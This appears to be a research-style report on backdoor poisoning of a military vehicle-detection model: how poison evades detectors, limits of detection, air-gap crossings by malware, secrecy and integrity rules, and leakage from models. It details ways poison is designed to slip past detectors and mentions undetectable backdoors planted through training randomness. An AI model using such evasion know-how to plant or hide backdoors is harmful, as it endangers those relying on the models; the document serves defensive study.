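An adversary who knows how a detector works can design poison to avoid it. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), some attackers do this by changing how the model is trained, while others change only the data. An attacker can combine several data-only methods and use the same one with many kinds of poison. These methods matter more here because the adversary in the example cannot influence training on the Secret network.

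The Adap-Blend attack uses such tricks to mix poisoned images with clean ones in the model's features. It applies the trigger unevenly and adds "cover" images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested nine detectors against it, including their own. The poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned images the detector found, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

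| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.4% / 21.5% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| SCAn | Did not identify the poisoned class | Did not identify the poisoned class |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 9.9% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| Confusion Training | 0.0% / 5.6% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0% / 5.0% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
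| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and the researchers specified which class was poisoned and how many images to look for. No earlier detector did well on both datasets without many false alarms. Across the study's twelve attacks, each of those detectors also missed at least a fifth of the poison in at least one test on each dataset.

SCR needs 30 trusted images per class, which would be 150 for the vehicle detector. It approximates each suspect image as a weighted average of trusted images with the same label and subtracts that average. It then checks whether the remainders of many images point in the same direction, as they should if the images share a trigger. Averaged over all attacks, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones.

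SCR's results depend on comparing classes. It searches for individual poisoned images only in a class that looks unusual next to the others, and without comparing classes first it wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. It also assumes that the attacker wants the model to report a single class. An attacker who targeted two of the vehicle detector's five classes might weaken the comparison, though Yang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. SCR would also have fewer classes to compare than in the experiments, which used 10, 100 or 200.

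The share of poison within a class also differs. Tiny ImageNet has 500 pictures per class, so 300 poisoned pictures with the same label make up more than a third of that class. The 100 tanks in the example are hidden among 20,000 trucks, so they make up about 0.5% of their class.

Poison is also harder to detect when some classes are much larger than others. A vehicle dataset is likely to contain many more cars than tanks, and *RPP* (2026) found that existing detectors miss more poison and raise more false alarms on such data. It describes its own detector as certified, meaning that it has a mathematical guarantee, and reports that it remains effective on uneven data. Every such guarantee depends on assumptions, and the office would need to know whether its images meet them.

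Poison that is harder to detect may also be less effective. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the suspect model with CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with text. The paper tests this method against Adap-Blend, an attack that makes the trigger fainter and randomly hides parts of it. The detector missed many poisoned pictures, but these carried only a weak trigger, and it caught most of the strongly marked ones. The attack still planted a working backdoor.

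### False alarms

Because poison is rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more innocent images than poisoned ones. Suppose a detector finds half the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. On the vehicle dataset, it would return

- 0.5 × 100 = 50 poisoned images
- 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 clean images

Only about one in 21 of the flagged images is poisoned. The total number of flagged images is little evidence of poisoning, because the same detector would flag about 1,000 images in a clean dataset.

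The office could review all 1,049 flagged images in about three hours. If the reviewers recognised the mislabelled tanks, they would confirm about 50 and know that someone had tampered with the data. If the poisoned images had correct labels and the reviewers recognised one in ten, they would find about five, still enough to raise the alarm. A random check would cover about one poisoned image in the same time.

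Alternatively, the office could delete everything the detector flagged. Losing about 1% of the images would do little harm on average, but detectors tend to flag whatever is unusual. The office might lose most of its pictures of tanks under camouflage nets, for example, and the model might then miss such tanks. The 50 poisoned images that the detector missed would also remain, and whether they are enough to plant a backdoor depends on the attack.

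Some methods discard much more. The published version of spectral signatures requires the user to estimate the maximum number of poisoned images, then removes one and a half times that many from every class. If the office correctly estimated that there were at most 100 poisoned images, the method would remove 150 images from each of the five classes, and at least 650 of those 750 images would be clean.

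Han and colleagues achieved far fewer false alarms by using examples of confirmed poison. Their detector, SAGE, compares each image with a small set that an expert has already marked as clean or poisoned, and flags those that most resemble the poison. In a clean-label test on Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 61 clean ones in the training set of 100,000. Removing the flagged images cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, even though about half the poison remained.

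In the tests on CIFAR-10, the expert's set contained only 22 images, two of them poisoned. For attacks aimed at a single image, including gradient matching, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from every class, false alarms rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Four clean-label backdoor attacks still worked on 13% to 46% of marked images after cleaning.

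The program office would first have to find two poisoned images. If reviewers recognise one in ten of the poisoned images they see, they would need to look through about 20,000 photographs on average, which would take roughly 56 hours. A weapon programme could spare that time, but an office would be likely to do this only if it already suspected tampering. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could try to make poison that looks less like the confirmed examples and more like the clean ones.

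### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these difficulties are partly unavoidable. Aleksander Mądry, who helped to develop spectral signatures, is one of the researchers. Earlier detectors treat poisoned images as outliers that do not belong with the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues treat the trigger as a feature like any other, such as ears in a picture of a cat. Their argument has four steps:

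1. A trigger is something that an image either contains or does not, just like a natural feature.
2. Ordinary datasets already contain features that work like triggers.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like a natural feature.
4. Nobody has an exact description of what ordinary image datasets look like, so there is no standard against which a trigger would stand out.

They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can reliably tell a backdoor from a natural feature.

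For the second step, they point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with ImageNet. They also cite work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to label them as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found small patches that work like triggers in models trained on clean data. Clean data can therefore produce models with backdoor-like weaknesses, but many attackers' images still differ statistically from natural ones, as the success of detectors against standard attacks shows.

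For the third step, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to classify pictures containing a hat as cats. The researchers call the edited pictures "at least somewhat" realistic and suggest that better editing could make them look unaltered. The experiment shows that a plausible object can serve as a trigger, but a careful inspector might still have noticed the pasted hats.

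The fourth step is the most important, because a mathematical guarantee needs some description of clean data. The guarantee for spectral signatures, for instance, requires a limit on how much clean images vary. Nobody can check that limit for all possible photographs of vehicles, but an office can collect a few hundred photographs it trusts and compare the rest with those.

The argument also leaves out what people know about the world. Suppose a labeller marked every tank beside a shipping container as "cargo_truck". Software that has only the dataset cannot determine whether those labels are wrong, but any soldier can. A second team could find the errors by labelling the images again. The example does not refute the argument, because relying on the team's knowledge is itself an assumption about the data, but it shows that such an assumption can sometimes be reliable and take little effort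 to apply.

Clean-label triggers are harder to detect by inspection. If an adversary arranges for many trucks to stand beside containers, the labels are all correct, and an honest photographer at a port could have taken the same pictures. In either case, the detector may learn to associate containers with trucks, and the office would have to correct the imbalance, for instance by adding pictures of tanks beside containers.

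Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that defenders should choose their assumptions openly, because each has a weakness. Detectors that search for separate groups in a model's features assume that poisoned examples form such a group, which the Adap-Blend attack is designed to prevent. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, so a larger one, such as a hat, can evade them. Some assume that poisoned images do not help the model on clean images, but clean-label attacks can violate this assumption.

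### Looking for the strongest feature

The researchers propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ such images. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

In an invented example, a detector gives a tank bearing the adversary's trigger a 5% probability of being a truck when the training data contains no poisoned images, and 95% when it contains 100. Each poisoned image adds 0.9 percentage points on average, so the trigger's strength, meaning the effect of adding one more image that contains it, must be at least that high at some point. Adding another picture containing grass would change almost nothing. A natural feature stronger than the adversary's trigger would itself make a better trigger, so the researchers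 see no reason to flag the adversary's first.

Researchers trained 100,000 models on random portions of CIFAR-10 and recorded how each model's predictions depended on which images it had seen. They then removed the tenth of the images with the most suspicious scores, or a fifth in one test with more poison. In one test, a model trained without any defence classified only 19.9% of marked images correctly. Cleaning the data raised this to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. In the same test, activation clustering left accuracy on marked images at 19.7%, and spectral signatures raised it only to 31.0%. The researchers' method kept accuracy on marked images above 83% in all eight tests.

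In one test, the assumption initially failed. Poison made up 5% of the data, and the models had already learned the backdoor from half the training set, so extra poisoned images made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller portions, but they could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, and an office would not know that.

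The method also takes a lot of computation. If training the vehicle detector took one hour on one processor, 100,000 training runs would take more than 11 years of processor time. A large computing centre could manage that, but few program offices would use that much computing on a dataset they had no reason to doubt. The method would also flag some harmless images in a clean dataset, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too.

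A stronger impossibility result applies to finished models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can make a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but contains a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. The trainer can do this by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. The result does not apply to the adversary in the example, who can alter images but not the office's training. It would matter if the office took a model's weights from an outside developer, who controls the training.

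## Does an air gap protect a model trained on outside data?

An air gap makes a military model harder to attack, but it does little against poison that the program office carries across itself. The opposite view turned up in the 2020 audit, where a Marine Corps analyst saw no threat to AI systems that had no internet connection. Spelled out as an argument, it runs:

1. An attacker cannot reach the classified network.
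2. An attack on the model requires reaching the classified network.
3. Therefore the model is safe.

An air gap protects a model trained on outside data if the gap keeps attackers out and if keeping attackers out is enough to protect the model. The first premise is unreliable because malware on removable drives has reached isolated networks several times. The second is false for poisoned training data, which harms the model even if no attacker ever enters the network.

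### Malware that crossed air gaps

In 2008, someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified American military network to a classified one, and the drive also carried over a worm called agent.btz. The worm spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security quotes William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary: "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." Lynn wrote that the worm set up a position "from which data could be transferred to servers under foreign control" (Associated Press, 2010), but this does not establish that anyone stole military plans.

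Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) calls the worm "relatively unsophisticated". Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that people inside the military were not convinced. If their doubts were justified, the air gap failed without a spy service trying to defeat it. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, dates the Pentagon's focus on cyberdefence to this incident.

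Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers identified in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage across an air gap. It spread partly on USB drives and reached the control equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Its designers had built a description of the target into the code, so it could work without live instructions from outside.

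Later cases involve spying. The security company ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen data from isolated government computers. SC Media's *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* places the computers in two government offices in Europe. According to the news digest Colostate: Tech & News, ESET reported that the group breached a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024.

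The most recent account comes from the research laboratory of Zscaler, a security vendor. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes tools that the laboratory found in December 2025 and attributes with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Two of the tools work together:

- One waits for a removable drive with at least two gigabytes free. It hides the user's files and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place. If the user plugs the drive into an isolated computer and clicks on what looks like a document, the shortcut starts the malware.
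- The other keeps a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the Windows recycle bin. The operators leave commands there for a particular computer, which the malware recognises by a code computed from its hardware. The results travel back in the same folder when somebody returns the drive to a connected machine.

Park analysed the tools but names no organisation that they breached. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, which suggests that the target was an individual interested in North Korean media. The tools show that a state-backed group was working on crossing air gaps in 2025, but they are not evidence that it entered a military network.

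All these attacks needed malicious code to run on the isolated network, and the best-documented ones needed somebody to carry a drive there. A military can make such attacks much less likely by sending its data through guards and scanning the few discs it allows. But even if no hostile code ever ran on the Secret network, the 100 altered photographs in the vehicle-detector dataset would still get in.

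### How poison works without access

The program office chose the photographs, got approval for the transfer and sent them through the guard. The adversary had finished its work on the contractor's network months earlier. The table compares what an attacker needs in each case.

| Need | Malware on a removable drive | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A user who does not know the drive is infected | An office that moves the data on purpose, with approval |
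| Hostile code on the isolated network | Yes | No, because the office's own training software builds the backdoor |
| A channel for commands | Sometimes, as with APT37's hidden folder | No, because training fixes the behaviour |
| Activation | A command, a click or a condition in the code | A trigger in front of the camera |
| A way out | Yes, to steal data | No, if the aim is sabotage |

The trigger reaches the finished detector through the drone's camera. Someone paints a yellow square on a tank's roof, the drone photographs the tank, and the detector reports a truck, all without a message passing through any network. The backdoor would still work if the office blocked every radio signal to the aircraft, because the camera has to take in images from outside to be useful.

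*Access Control*, a lecture from a Purdue University computer security course, points out that someone must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Cutting off an attacker's view of a network therefore protects its secrets more than the accuracy of its data.

Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, listed "the supplying of false data" among the ways one part of a computer system could sabotage another. He compared indirect sabotage to hiding poison in someone's food. He wrote that defending against it requires knowing, every time a program uses information, where that information came from and the path it took.

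Poisoned data is also more limited than malware. APT37's operators can send new commands each time the drive comes back, but the vehicle detector can only make the mistake it learned in training. It cannot copy files or attack other machines, and the adversary cannot change the trigger after the transfer.

### What the secrecy rules allow

The transfer breaks no secrecy rule. The standard rules for classified computers come from a model that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to develop at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government. The model gives each running program and each file a security level. Write $\lambda(s)$ for the level of program $s$ and $\lambda(o)$ for the level of file $o$. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the two rules as follows:

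- Program $s$ can read file $o$ only if $\lambda(s) \ge \lambda(o)$.
- Program $s$ can write to file $o$ only if $\lambda(s) \le \lambda(o)$.

A program must satisfy both rules and also have ordinary permission from whoever controls the file. The reading rule stops an unclassified program from opening a Secret file. The writing rule, which stops a Secret program from copying what it has read into an unclassified file, applies to programs and not their users. Even if a cleared person knows better than to put a secret in an unclassified document, the software they are running may contain hidden code that does so.

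The training program on the Secret network can read the contractor's unclassified photographs, because Secret is higher than Unclassified, and it can write the weights to a Secret file.

Sandhu points out that the writing rule lets an unclassified program write to a Secret file that it is not allowed to read, and so may let it damage the file. Some systems therefore use a stricter version that lets programs write only at their own level. That would stop the contractor's software from altering a Secret dataset directly, but it would not keep out the yellow squares, because the poison gets into the model when the training program reads down to the unclassified photographs, which the stricter version still allows.

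### What the integrity rules forbid

Biba turned the same machinery towards sabotage. He gave each program and file an integrity level, written here as $\omega$, according to how much damage improper changes could cause. Of the several policies he compared, the one he recommended was strict integrity, which has three rules:

- Program $s$ can read file $o$ only if $\omega(s) \le \omega(o)$.
- Program $s$ can write to file $o$ only if $\omega(o) \le \omega(s)$.
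- Program $s_1$ can call on program $s_2$ only if $\omega(s_2) \le \omega(s_1)$.

The first two rules reverse the inequalities in Bell-LaPadula, so a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or alter anything more trustworthy. The third stops a low-integrity program from getting a more privileged one to act on its behalf.

Suppose the program office rates its training program "high" because the weights will go into a weapon, and rates the contractor's network "low". The two sets of rules then produce these results.

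| Operation | Bell-LaPadula | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The training program reads the contractor's photographs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The training program writes the weights to a Secret, high-integrity file | Allowed | Allowed |
| The contractor's software writes labels straight into a Secret, high-integrity folder | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The training program writes the weights to the contractor's server | Forbidden | Allowed |

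Neither set of rules is enough alone, because strict integrity would allow the office to send a secret model to the contractor, and Bell-LaPadula would allow poisoned data from the contractor into the model.

The office cannot escape the integrity rules by rating the training program "low". The program could then read the photographs, but it could no longer write a high-integrity weights file. Biba proved that this holds however many steps there are. Suppose program $s_1$ reads the photographs $o_1$ and writes the weights $o_2$, and program $s_2$ reads the weights and writes the file on the drone, $o_3$. Applying the writing and reading rules in turn gives

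$$\omega(o_3) \le \omega(s_2) \le \omega(o_2) \le \omega(s_1) \le \omega(o_1)$$

The file on the drone cannot have higher integrity than the photographs it came from. If the drone's software requires high integrity, it may not load that file.

A military could in principle enforce both sets of rules. Sandhu explains that a single label cannot serve for both, because a program could then read and write only at its own level and no photograph could move up. With separate labels for secrecy and integrity, an operation must satisfy both models, and only the second row of the table does. Sandhu wrote in 1993 that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military already worked this way.

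A strict integrity policy would forbid the office to train on outside data at all, and Biba expected some users to find it too cumbersome. His looser alternative, the ring policy, controls who can change a file but lets programs read anything, leaving each program to check what it reads. The office handles the vehicle dataset in much the same way, since nothing makes it check the labels. Biba warned that the ring policy offers no explicit protection against indirect sabotage.

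If the military wants outside data, some exception is unavoidable. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a refinement of the original secrecy model, already exempted trustworthy programs from the writing rule if somebody had shown that they would not leak. The equivalent for integrity would be a trusted step that raises the integrity level of the photographs before training. Somebody would have to show that this step catches false labels, which a guard's format checks miss.

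### What a classification marking means

A classification marking indicates how much harm disclosure could do, not whether the data is accurate. The annotation that calls a tank a "cargo_truck" is marked "UNCLASSIFIED", as the correct annotation would be. If the office copied it into a Secret dataset and marked it "SECRET", the annotation would still be wrong.

Biba illustrated the difference with a database of transport routes between American states. Many people need to read it for ordinary purposes, so it should have a low secrecy level. Military planners would depend on it in a national emergency, so it also needs strong protection against changes, and a single marking cannot express both requirements.

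He thought people were different, because someone trustworthy enough to keep a secret is unlikely to sabotage the data. On that view, a labeller's clearance is some evidence that they did not sabotage the labels, but the file's classification marking is not.

Even an integrity label would not certify that the data is true. Biba defined integrity as keeping to a defined standard of behaviour, however good or bad that standard is, and he assumed that the system had worked properly to begin with. He also set aside accidental errors, so a system that enforced strict integrity could preserve a labeller's honest mistake for years.

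### What isolation takes away from an adversary

The air gap protects against poisoning mainly by denying the adversary feedback. Someone who can query a model can try a trigger, see the result, and prepare better images for the next delivery. The adversary on the contractor's network can send in 100 images but cannot see how they affect the model.

The adversary may also not know what type of network the office trains, and clean-label attacks can work much less often on a type the adversary did not prepare for. The adversary cannot see how the office processes the images either, and resizing might make the square too small for the detector to learn.

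The final mix of data is also hidden from outsiders. If the office adds 300,000 secret images of its own, the altered images fall from 0.1% of the training set to 0.025%. It is unclear how much this dilution helps, as with buying more clean images.

Finally, isolation makes the weights hard to steal. An adversary with a copy of the model could run it privately on thousands of pictures, test whether the backdoor works, and look for other weaknesses that don't depend on poisoned training data.

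These protections have gaps. Many programmes start from a public detector, so an adversary could reasonably guess the model's design. The adversary can also learn the classes and labelling instructions from the contractor's files, buy similar commercial images, build an imitation model and test attacks on it. Once the drones are flying, the adversary can see the results despite the air gap. For example, an army could paint squares on half its tanks and compare how many in each half are hit.

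### A worked example of the odds

The invented probabilities illustrate how much having to guess could lower the adversary's chance of success. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did, so multiplying them gives the chance that every step succeeds. The right-hand column is for an adversary who can study the office's methods and test the detector while preparing the poison.

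| Step | With the air gap | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The office trains on the altered images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The alteration survives resizing, cropping and re-encoding | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The detector learns the backdoor | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The trigger is visible when a drone photographs a marked tank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.045 | 0.18 |

In this example, the air gap cuts the probability for a single photograph from 18% to 4.5%. It helps only at the two middle steps, because the choice of supplier and the weather over the tank do not depend on whether the office's network is isolated.

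The first three steps happen once, but the last happens every time a drone passes a marked tank. The chance that the detector contains a working backdoor is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. If drones photograph five marked tanks under unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one square is visible is $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. The overall chance of at least one mistake is then about 0.09 × 0.97, or 8.7%, nearly twice the figure for one photograph.

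An adversary can also attack more than one programme. With ten programmes and a 9% chance at each, the chance of at least one working backdoor is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{10} \approx 0.61$$

This assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If one contractor labels the data for all ten programmes, the backdoors will tend to succeed or fail together.

The answer depends heavily on the third step, the probability that the model learns the backdoor, which is the least certain. A probability of 0.1 would lower the chance of a working backdoor to 3%, and 0.9 would raise it to 27%. Nobody has published a measurement of this probability for a military detector. The chain also leaves out inspection, and if the office had an even chance of finding the poison, all the figures for a single programme would halve.

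### Has anyone poisoned a military model this way?

The best-documented military uses of outside data, Google's work on Project Maven and Appen's language contracts, include no proven tampering, but that is weak evidence of how often poisoning has happened in secret.

A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Ordinary detectors sometimes mistake tanks for trucks, so a drone crew would have little reason to suspect sabotage after one such error. An adversary might also wait until a war starts to use the trigger. And if a military did find a backdoor, it would probably classify the discovery. The agent.btz worm spread across many Pentagon computers, but the Pentagon kept quiet about it from 2008 until August 2010.

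An adversary often has simpler options than poisoning training data. Camouflage nets and inflatable decoys can fool a drone without anyone breaking into a contractor, and they do not depend on which images an office buys. A spy service that gets into a contractor's network might prefer to stay hidden and steal things. These reasons suggest such attacks are uncommon, but they are weaker for a large programme whose model many units use, because one success there would be worth far more.

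### Isolation and the recall of bad data

An air gap can make poisoning harder to repair. If the contractor discovers a break-in a year after delivering the vehicle dataset, it may not know which military programme received its work, since customers can hide their identity, and it cannot check the Secret network. The warning has to reach someone who knows about both the contract and the classified system.

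That person then has to find the affected images. If the guard re-encoded them, their hashes no longer match the contractor's. Other offices may also have copied them. Every model trained on them is suspect, and so is every model fine-tuned from one of those. If four offices each adapted the vehicle detector and installed their version on 30 drones, 120 aircraft need new weights, and staff may have to update them by hand. The contractor cannot easily help, because reports of the detector's mistakes are likely to be classified.

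The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove the agent.btz worm, according to the Wikipedia article *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*. Poisoned training data is only loosely comparable because it does not spread by itself. But technicians can search each computer for a worm's known code, while a file of poisoned weights contains nothing comparable to search for, so the office has to rely on records of what went into each model.

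Biba proposed a record of this kind. Each file would carry a "corruption level", the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced it. The mark would pass from the contractor's photographs to the weights, and from the weights to any model fine-tuned from them. Biba considered the scheme useless for preventing sabotage, because it only records the damage afterwards. An office deciding which models to withdraw would need that record, but it would also have to add the name of the source, because the level alone shows only that low-integrity data got in.

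## What can leak when data, labels or models move down?

Once the vehicle detector is in use, the drones record new images on the Secret network, and analysts notice vehicles that the detector missed. The program office wants those images labelled so that it can train a better version. The contractor that labelled the first 100,000 images is cheaper than cleared staff but works on the low side, so using it means moving the new images down.

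Companies and allies also need material from the high side. A firm that maintains the detector may need to see the detector's mistakes, and an allied army that flies the same drone may want the weights. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that over-classified information may not reach organisations that need it, particularly in coalitions (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

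### What an image gives away

An adversary who recognises a vehicle in a released image can measure the camera that took it. If a tank 7.8 metres long covers 26 pixels, each pixel covers 7.8 ÷ 26 = 0.3 metres of ground. If the adversary also knows that the drone flew at 3,000 metres, the camera's angle per pixel is

$$\theta \approx \frac{0.3}{3{,}000} = 0.0001 \text{ radians}$$

From 9,000 metres, each pixel would then cover 90 centimetres, and the tank would be less than nine pixels long. An army could use such figures to judge how high a drone can fly and still recognise its vehicles. If the office releases a copy at half the width and height, the adversary learns only that the camera resolves 60 centimetres or better, but the labellers get a worse picture.

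An adversary can locate an image even after its coordinates are deleted from the file, by matching roads and rivers to commercial satellite images. Shadows help show when the image was taken. If a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. On a known date at a known place, that leaves at most two possible times, and the shadow's direction shows which is right.

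The picture also reveals details about its sensor. An infrared image shows that the drone can work at night. Small sensor defects recur across images, so an adversary with enough images may be able to tell which came from the same camera. Unlike a commercial photograph, an image from a military drone also shows where the military chose to look.

### Class lists and error reports

The detector's five classes, from car to tank, reveal little, since any army would want to find them. A sixth class named after a particular missile launcher would reveal much more, because the military would be unlikely to pay for thousands of labels unless it expected to encounter that launcher. The labelling instructions might also list the features that distinguish the launcher from an ordinary truck, which its owner could then cover up. A missing class is weaker evidence of what the military is looking for,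 because the office may have a second detector that includes it.

Labels may also reveal what analysts can see. If the office sends the contractor a few examples labelled by cleared staff, a box marked "tank" around what looks like a bush would show that the camouflage failed.

Error reports are probably the most useful items to an adversary. If the detector finds 92% of tanks in the open but only 40% of those under nets, an army with 100 tanks could cut the expected number of detections from 92 to 40 by covering them with nets. An adversary could also guess this weakness from the images sent back for labelling. If nets appeared in 5% of the original images and appear in 60% of the new batch, anyone who sees both can guess that the detector has trouble with nets.

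Sending images down for relabeling could also give an adversary who poisoned the original dataset the feedback that the air gap denied it. Analysts who notice some tanks reported as trucks may send those images to the contractor for new labels. An intruder still on the contractor's network would then see the yellow squares on the tanks and know that the backdoor works. The office, however, might also notice that all these tanks have a yellow square.

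### Classification by compilation

Under American rules, officials can classify a collection of unclassified items only if the items together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and disclosing that connection would be harmful enough to justify classification. This is called classification by compilation. In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) tells teams that build AI systems to consider the risks of aggregating information and to discuss them with classification authorities and data owners.

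Suppose the office adds the class "bridging vehicle" to the detector. The class name is unclassified because many armies use such vehicles to cross rivers. The office also buys 2,000 commercial images of one river crossing. The list of their coordinates is also unclassified, because anybody can buy the same images.

An adversary may want to know which of 20 river crossings the military is watching and which of ten kinds of vehicle it expects there, a total of 200 combinations. The class list alone narrows these to 20, and the coordinates alone narrow them to ten. Together they leave one, which shows that the military expects somebody to bridge the river there. If that expectation rests on secret intelligence, an official could reasonably classify the two lists together, even though a contractor could hold either one on an unclassified network.

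In practice the inference would be less certain, since the office might have bought the images for their low price. But it becomes stronger with each delivery, and the deliveries may cross months apart. A guard that checks one file at a time has no basis for blocking either list. Even a human reviewer would need to know what the office had released before and what other offices had released about the same river.

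Software makes it easier to piece such information together. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) argues that large language models could help the government redact and declassify documents, but that adversaries could use such models to exploit what it releases.

### What a trained model can reveal

Weights can leak training data too. A model memorises a training example when someone can recover the example from the weights, or at least confirm that it was in the training set.

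The vehicle detector's weights are too small to hold copies of all its training photographs. They total 100 megabytes, or about 1,000 bytes per photograph, while an uncompressed photograph takes up 1,228,800 bytes. The detector also outputs boxes rather than pictures. But it may perform better on images it was trained on, which could let an attacker infer whether a particular image was in the training data. DoD lists this kind of attack among the threats to AI development.

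Suppose the loss is below 0.05 for 90% of the training images and for 30% of similar images that the office never used. An adversary has a photograph that it thinks has an even chance of being in the training set, and finds a loss below 0.05. The chance rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

An adversary who had started from a chance of 1% would have ended at about 3%. The attack requires the photograph itself and a way to run the detector, so it mostly confirms suspicions. If the detector was trained on secret images, the attack could still reveal that the military had obtained a particular picture. An allied army that receives the weights file also learns the number of classes and often their names.

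A language model is a greater risk because it produces text. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next word in the training documents. If a model gives each of 20 successive words a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole passage about once in a million attempts. At 0.99 per word, it will do so 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). Researchers have recovered verbatim training passages, including personal details, from commercial and open models. They usually recover a small share of the training text, and passages that occur many times are more likely to be recovered.

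Models memorise some passages of their training data and not others, so German (2026) goes beyond the evidence in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* by writing that the right prompts could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. However, developers cannot reliably predict which passages a determined user could recover, so a security officer has little choice but to plan as if any of them could be.

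### How secret is a model trained on secrets?

The Bell-LaPadula rules from the previous section give a strict answer. For a training program $s$ that reads the data $o_{\text{data}}$ and writes the weights $o_{\text{weights}}$, they require

$$\lambda(o_{\text{data}}) \le \lambda(s) \le \lambda(o_{\text{weights}})$$

The weights must therefore be classified at least as highly as the most secret training example, even if the model memorised nothing. One Top Secret report among 100,000 unclassified documents makes the weights Top Secret. An official could in principle downgrade them later, but nobody can read through 25 million weights and remove the secrets, as a reviewer can black out a name in a report.

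The rule sets only a minimum. A model trained entirely on Secret reports might combine them into a conclusion that an official would classify as Top Secret, a case of compilation inside a model. An undated post on a blog hosted by Canisius, an American university, argues that the model itself would then become Top Secret and that its operators would have to take it offline and sanitise the machines. That is one writer's reasoning, not an official rule. The DoD guide makes a milder recommendation, that system owners examine a system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation and consider whether it needs a different Impact Level. It leaves the final decision to the authorising official and does not cover how to handle different classification levels.

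Even text written by a high-side model may need care before it is sent down to train other models. In the subliminal-learning experiments, models passed on habits and skills, not documents, so the results are only a reason for caution.

### The plan to train on classified data

In early 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data. It cited a US defence official. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the result as separate versions for military use. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives more of the arrangements:

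- The companies would train a copy of a model in an accredited data centre, alongside the classified data.
- The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data.
- Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance.
- Before any of this, the Pentagon would test how well the models perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery.

Commercial models could already read classified documents and answer questions about them without any change to their weights. Training would put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts covered training only for older computer-vision models and on commercially available data.

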